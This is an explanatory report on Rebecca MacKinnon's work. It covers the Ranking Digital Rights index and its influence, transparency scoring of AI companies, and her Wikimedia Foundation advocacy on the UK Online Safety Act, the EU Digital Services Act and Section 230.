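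Lauren Kogen looked more closely at how the ranking might work. For *From Statistics to Stories* (2024), she used an evaluation of RDR that included a review of its internal documents and interviews with representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She wanted to know whether an index, which sounds like a dull thing, could help a social movement communicate. She found that it could, because RDR gave campaigners information that was easy to understand, newsworthy and adaptable to their own purposes. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, summarise her conclusion as a finding that RDR had "clear influence". (They also say it ranked 26 companies in 2018, which was the number in 2020.)

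Kogen's interviews are good evidence that people used the index, and they suggest how it could affect a company. They cannot show how much a company would have changed without it, because there was no comparable group of companies that RDR had not scored.

Bommasani and colleagues describe a study of face recognition that came closer to such a comparison. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii worked much better for some groups than for others. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that those three companies had greatly reduced the gaps, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, still had gaps about as large as the first three had started with. Five companies is a small sample, but being named probably made a difference. The researchers also tested the actual products, whereas RDR reads documents.

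RDR's later results show that other forces can be stronger. Twitter had long led the platforms when Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and took it private. In Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025), the company, now called X, had dropped to seventh, the steepest fall RDR had ever recorded. X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025), and reportedly removed earlier ones going back to 2011. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved most, which RDR attributed mainly to a government crackdown on the industry and pressure from international investors. They still published nothing about their own government's demands for censorship and user data.

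### The trouble with scoring documents

The most serious objection to the index is that a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it. MacKinnon had avoided this problem in her blog test by measuring what companies did. But that method would be very hard to repeat for dozens of companies around the world, especially for their handling of secret government demands, which outsiders cannot test by experiment. Documents can at least be compared, and a company can check whether RDR has read them correctly.

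The objection has less force for some questions, because users need the company to publish the information. In 2024 CelcomDigi, a Malaysian operator, said it would follow a government request to block all text messages containing web links or personal information. It never disclosed how many it blocked. Customers whose messages are blocked would benefit directly from better disclosure. A written promise is also useful when a company breaks it, because in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false privacy promise as a deceptive practice.

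Other results are more awkward for RDR. MTN rose from sixth to second among the telephone companies between 2022 and 2026. In that time it also left GNI, whose assessors look at what companies did with real government demands. MTN had become more open on paper while giving up one of the few outside checks on its conduct. RDR criticised the departure and noted in *Telecommunications companies* (2026) that leaving GNI had weakened Vodafone's transparency. MTN's case suggests that a ranking works best alongside something like GNI and cannot fully replace it.

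### RDR today

MacKinnon left for the Wikimedia Foundation in 2021. New America later handed RDR to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental issues. RDR became independent in April 2026, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Jan Rydzak is its executive director. Superbloom Design, another non-profit, acts as its fiscal sponsor, which lets RDR receive money without being a separate legal entity. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, RDR announced that MacKinnon is one of four community advisors and promised investigations of surveillance, streaming, gaming and financial technology companies.

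RDR now ranks platforms and telephone companies in separate editions. The 2025 platform edition covered 14 companies. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* (2025) lists the top scores as 50 per cent for Microsoft, 49 for Alphabet and 47 for Meta. RDR found that the companies were training AI models on data from billions of users who could not opt out.

The latest edition, published on 22 June 2026, covered 12 telephone companies. They averaged 34 out of 100, up from 29 in 2022. Nine improved, with much of the progress in the lower half of the table. Telefónica stayed first with 57 despite a slight decline, and Qatar's Ooredoo stayed last with 14. Mexico's América Móvil joined MTN in the top three, the first time two companies from outside Europe and the United States had ranked there together.

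Most of the improvement was in governance, such as giving directors responsibility for human rights. All 12 companies now say they conduct some form of human rights or risk assessment. But Ranking Digital Rights concluded in *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026) that the industry had become less open than it was four years earlier about shutdowns and censorship demands, the subjects that had brought MacKinnon to GNI.

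The companies also did badly on AI. Eleven of the 12 had published at least some general principles, and six said they assessed the effects of their AI or algorithms on human rights, usually without much detail. Only Bharti Airtel, an Indian operator and the one company with no published AI principles, clearly said that it used customers' data to develop algorithms. None of the 12 said whether customers could refuse this use of their data. Counting disclosures can mislead here, because a customer would probably learn more from Airtel's one specific admission than from the others' general statements.

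### Scoring AI companies

Researchers have since used similar methods to score AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites MacKinnon's index as an earlier example of scoring companies repeatedly, and also cites Kogen's finding that the index helped social movements. The paper draws more directly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

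That index offers some evidence that scoring companies can lead them to disclose more. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Bommasani and colleagues had changed their method between the two rounds, asking developers to send information instead of searching for what was public. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Five of the 19 developers approached did not provide reports, so the later average may overstate the industry's transparency. But the eight developers scored in both rounds all improved, by an average of 19 points, although OpenAI gained only one.

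Wang and colleagues examined promises that 16 companies had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The researchers divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

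The researchers gave the average score for protecting weights as 17 per cent in their summary but 23 per cent in their detailed results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has a zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed table. Either way the score is low, but a company that protects its weights well without saying so publicly gets the same score as one that does nothing. The researchers acknowledge that companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

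## What did she do at the Wikimedia Foundation, and what has she said about AI?

MacKinnon joined the Wikimedia Foundation after eight years of scoring platforms. The Foundation provides Wikipedia's software, servers and legal support, while volunteers write the articles, set the editorial rules and remove content that breaks them. Legislators who draft laws for large commercial platforms usually assume that employees decide what stays online, so applying those laws to Wikipedia could force the Foundation to overrule its volunteers or collect personal data about them.

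MacKinnon became the Wikimedia Foundation's first Vice President for Global Advocacy in September 2021 and stayed until late 2025. She had sat on its advisory board from 2007 to 2012 and helped launch the Hong Kong chapter of Creative Commons, which promotes the kind of free copyright licence that Wikipedia uses (Wikimedia Foundation, 2024).

### The job

MacKinnon set the strategy for dealing with governments and international bodies. By 2024 she had 11 colleagues, including specialists in Latin America, Asia, North America, disinformation and human rights. They lobbied for privacy law, looser copyright rules and limits on intermediary liability, and helped volunteers lobby too. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Kate Ruane, who had left the team by 2024, led a successful effort to get an American licence that let companies keep providing internet services in Russia.

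The Foundation's board approved a human rights policy on 8 December 2021 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2021). MacKinnon had been there for about ten weeks, so other people had probably done much of the work. Her team then had to carry it out, partly by assessing how Wikimedia's projects affected people's rights, as Ranking Digital Rights asked companies to do. The Foundation expected this to take "many years" (Wikimedia Foundation, 2021).

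In an interview with York and Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, probably from 2024, MacKinnon said Belarus had jailed volunteers for fighting disinformation on Wikipedia. Russia was using its disinformation law to threaten Wikipedia because articles called the war in Ukraine an invasion.

In the same interview she described two questions she put to lawmakers. The first was whether a proposed law would break Wikipedia, in which case she considered it a bad law. The second was how someone with no respect for courts or democratic institutions might use the law after a "bad election". The first question became the Wikimedia Foundation's *The Wikipedia Test* (June 2025), which argued that a law that harms Wikipedia probably harms other community-run sites too.

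The second question is harder to use as a test, since almost any power is dangerous in the wrong hands. MacKinnon thought limits on speech, including those set by governments, could be legitimate if they were necessary and proportionate, and if people could see who had imposed them and hold that person or body to account.

### The Online Safety Act

Her best-documented campaign was against parts of Britain's Online Safety Bill. The bill required platforms to keep illegal content away from everyone and harmful content away from children. In an article for CEPA, a think tank, MacKinnon and Phil Bradley-Schmieg, a Foundation lawyer, argued that platforms would have to predict whether each new upload was illegal and how old each reader was. They argued that platforms would remove lawful material too, because they faced large fines for missing something.

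The two also distrusted the category of "harmful" content because its meaning depends on who is in government. They pointed out that from 1988 to 2003, Britain banned teaching children that homosexuality was acceptable.

She also worried that age checks would create records that a government could demand or a hacker could steal, whereas Wikipedia tries to collect as little information about its readers as it can. In the BBC's *Wikipedia criticises 'harsh' new Online Safety Bill plans*, from January 2023, she gave the example of Wikipedia's page on the invasion of Ukraine, a page that is illegal in Russia. She argued that age checks would expose everyone, including children, "to greater harm".

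Nearly 50 Conservative MPs proposed toughening the bill with two-year prison sentences for managers who failed to stop children seeing harmful material. Labour and several prominent children's charities supported the idea, and ministers promised to introduce something similar. In reply to MacKinnon, the government said that the regulator, Ofcom, would concentrate on the riskiest services and that Wikipedia could keep its own moderation system if it dealt with illegal content and protected children. Officials also thought Wikipedia was unlikely to fall into Category 1, the services with the strictest duties.

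MacKinnon told York and Greene that nobody expects San Francisco to be completely safe for children, because a city that safe would be Pyongyang. This is a good argument against promising total safety, but cities do have special rules for children, such as age limits in bars, so the comparison doesn't settle whether websites should have them. Her case was strongest for Wikipedia, which doesn't carry advertisements or profile its readers. It has little bearing on services that do both, and she and Bradley-Schmieg wanted different duties for the two kinds of site.

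In May 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation announced in *Good intentions, bad effects* that it would not check users' ages "unless our own community demands it". Greenberg, in *Online Safety Bill*, quoted MacKinnon as saying that such checks would "violate our commitment" to collect minimal data, but City AM's *Wikipedia won’t comply with Online Safety Bill if passed, its charity warns* attributed the line to Lucy Crompton-Reid of Wikimedia UK, the British affiliate. MacKinnon and Crompton-Reid may both have been using an agreed statement.

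Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, asked for an exemption for encyclopaedias. That would have solved Wikipedia's problem but not the one Neil Brown, a solicitor, described to the BBC. Somebody running a photo-sharing server for fun would face pages of legal duties, with no foundation to pay for lawyers. So a bill can stop threatening Wikipedia and still be bad for small community sites, which the Foundation's test is supposed to protect.

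Parliament passed the bill in September 2023 without the exemption. MacKinnon said in UKTN's *Wikipedia host warns Online Safety Bill threatens UK presence* (2023) that the bill's requirements would "invalidate Wikipedia's volunteer-led model".

### The fight over Category 1

In early 2025 the government published the criteria for Category 1. A service qualifies if it has a system that recommends content and 34 million monthly users in Britain, or 7 million if users can also forward or share content. Wikipedia had about 26 million. To be sure of staying below the lower threshold, it would have had to turn away roughly three quarters of its British readers.

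The Foundation particularly feared a duty to let adults filter out anything written by people who had not verified their identity. Such a filter would hide some posts on a social network, but on Wikipedia it could remove parts of sentences. In the High Court judgment on the dispute, *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science Innovation and Technology*, Johnson (2025) noted that volunteers had edited an article on Elizabeth II more than 18,000 times and that 11 of them had worked on its first sentence.

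The Foundation and a volunteer administrator, whom the court called BLN, sued in May 2025. BLN had made almost 140,000 edits and wanted to stay anonymous because websites that target Wikipedia's administrators had published threats against them. As an example of how volunteers moderate, BLN described Wikipedia's article on the Southport attack of 29 July 2024. Users added unsourced and often false claims about the attacker, others quickly removed them, and BLN barred inexperienced editors from the page the day after the attack.

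Johnson accepted this evidence, which the government had not challenged. He also cited a study in which volunteers took a median of 61 seconds to remove content that broke Wikipedia's rules. But he dismissed the case in August 2025, partly because the Foundation did not tell the court that Wikipedia was in Category 1, as it was trying to persuade Ofcom of the opposite. It therefore could not show that the rules had violated its rights or were likely to.

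He also suggested that the Foundation might be able to comply by offering an optional filter that showed only pages whose current text came entirely from verified editors. Readers who turned it on would lose access to most of Wikipedia, but few people might choose to do so. He warned that the government did not have "a green light" to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia, and that the Foundation could return to court if it did.

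On 10 July 2026, after MacKinnon had left, Ofcom told the Foundation that Wikipedia was not in Category 1 for now. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists 11 services in that category, including Facebook, TikTok and Reddit. It lists Wikipedia separately as an "emerging" service, with reference to the threshold of 34 million users, so a larger readership could lead Ofcom to reconsider. In *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 designation under the UK Online Safety Act*, Bradley-Schmieg (2026) still called a future designation an "existential threat" and wanted a permanent exemption. He wrote that the Act's child safety rules already applied to Wikipedia, but he did not include age checks among the problems he described.

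So far, the officials who told the BBC that Wikipedia would probably escape have been right. MacKinnon still had reason to worry, because by July 2024 ministers were concerned enough about including online encyclopaedias to consider a special exception. The lawsuit was also a setback for people who wanted stronger rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it delayed Ofcom's decisions by about a year, which also held up the extra duties for Facebook and TikTok.

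### The European alternative

MacKinnon repeatedly told British lawmakers to look at the European Union's Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how platforms deal with illegal content. She and Bradley-Schmieg approved of it because it prohibits governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post, and because it recognises the difference between moderation by employees and moderation by a community.

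The Foundation had been a little less satisfied in May 2022. In an explanation published in The Signpost (2022), Wikipedia's community newspaper, it welcomed that the law left volunteers room to make and enforce their own rules, but it thought laws should actively promote community moderation and not just permit it.

Regulators have some reason to be cautious about that. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Worries Its Volunteer Editors Could Be Liable to Lawsuits* mentions a report, which Wikipedia disputed, that people working for the Saudi government had become administrators and manipulated articles about the country. Johnson also rejected the idea that a charity should get easier treatment because it makes no profit, since it is just as able to influence public debate.

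The European law did not exempt Wikipedia either. In April 2023 the European Commission classed it as a very large platform, the category with the heaviest duties. In *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act*, written after a year under these rules, Foundation lawyer Rogers asked governments to keep compliance costs reasonable for nonprofits. Wikipedia has kept operating in Europe, so the law has passed MacKinnon's test.

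### Section 230

In the United States the Foundation was defending an existing law, Section 230, which was passed in 1996 and generally protects websites from liability for what their users publish. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, which reached the Supreme Court in February 2023, the plaintiffs wanted to hold Google responsible for terrorist recruitment videos that it had hosted and recommended before an attack in Paris in 2015.

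The Foundation's lawyers told Gizmodo that a ruling against recommendations could also affect Wikipedia, where volunteers choose an article for the front page and decide which sources to link to. Courts usually dismissed lawsuits against Wikipedia early because of Section 230. Without it, the Foundation might have to remove legally defensible material because it could not afford to defend it in court.

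Free Press' *In Gonzalez v. Google, SCOTUS Must Balance Section 230's Free-Speech Protections* (2023) set out the other concern, that platforms should answer for harm they knowingly cause. The court avoided the question. It found that the plaintiffs would have lost even without Section 230, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, so the protection survived. The Foundation has needed it more often since. According to EFF's *The Internet Still Works* (2026), the Foundation received 664 requests to change or remove content in 2024, of which it granted four, compared with 304 requests over a two-year period a decade earlier.

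MacKinnon herself objected that politicians were attacking the wrong law. She told York and Greene that privacy law would do more good than changes to Section 230, returning to her argument at Ranking Digital Rights about platforms' business models.

She also spoke for the Foundation about a later Supreme Court case over Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could moderate. She argued that Wikipedia's quality depended on volunteers being free to make and enforce detailed rules. In July 2024 the court sent the disputes back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional.

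### After Wikimedia, and on AI

MacKinnon's profile at the Berkman Klein Center lists no publications from her fellowship there. She remains on the board of Wikimedia Europe, and in August she rejoined the Global Network Initiative as an independent member of its academic group.

Her most direct statement on AI is in *GNI Welcomes New Member* (2026), the Global Network Initiative's 18 August announcement of that return. She said that freedom of expression and privacy were already under threat, and that "AI has brought the challenge to a whole new level". She hoped to help improve how companies and governments protect both rights. She did not say which uses of AI concerned her most or what rules she wanted, which is normal for a welcome notice. Earlier that year, her fundraiser for Global Voices had presented its human writers and translators as an alternative to synthetic media.

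In the interview with York and Greene, she opposed laws requiring platforms to remove all disinformation, including deepfakes. She said platforms could almost never judge the context correctly, and would also remove satire, criticism and reporting about the disinformation. Her argument is persuasive for false claims about politics or medicine, which people have to repeat to correct. It is weaker for a fake sexual image of a real person, which a journalist can describe without showing, but she did not discuss that case.

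MacKinnon also said in the interview that freedom of expression in international law includes the freedom to form an opinion without interference. She argued that a platform therefore violates this right if it makes money by letting others manipulate its users without their knowledge, even if it never deletes anything they write. She was talking about social media and did not apply the argument to chatbots.

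Her detailed statements on regulation, too, are about platforms, but some of the laws she worked on now cover AI products. For example, ChatGPT's search function and an AI search assistant on Facebook have extra duties under Ofcom's register.

AI companies' use of Wikipedia is an awkward subject for supporters of free licences, because the licences let anyone reuse the articles, including companies that sell what they build. Khattar and Kostakis (2026) argue in *Mining the commons* that a few rich firms are turning volunteers' work into proprietary models worth billions. The Foundation sells some companies faster, large-scale access to its content. MacKinnon's article for CEPA, her interview with York and Greene and her statement on rejoining the Global Network Initiative do not address what AI companies owe Wikipedia. They also do not mention catastrophic AI risk or alignment, the problem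 of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.
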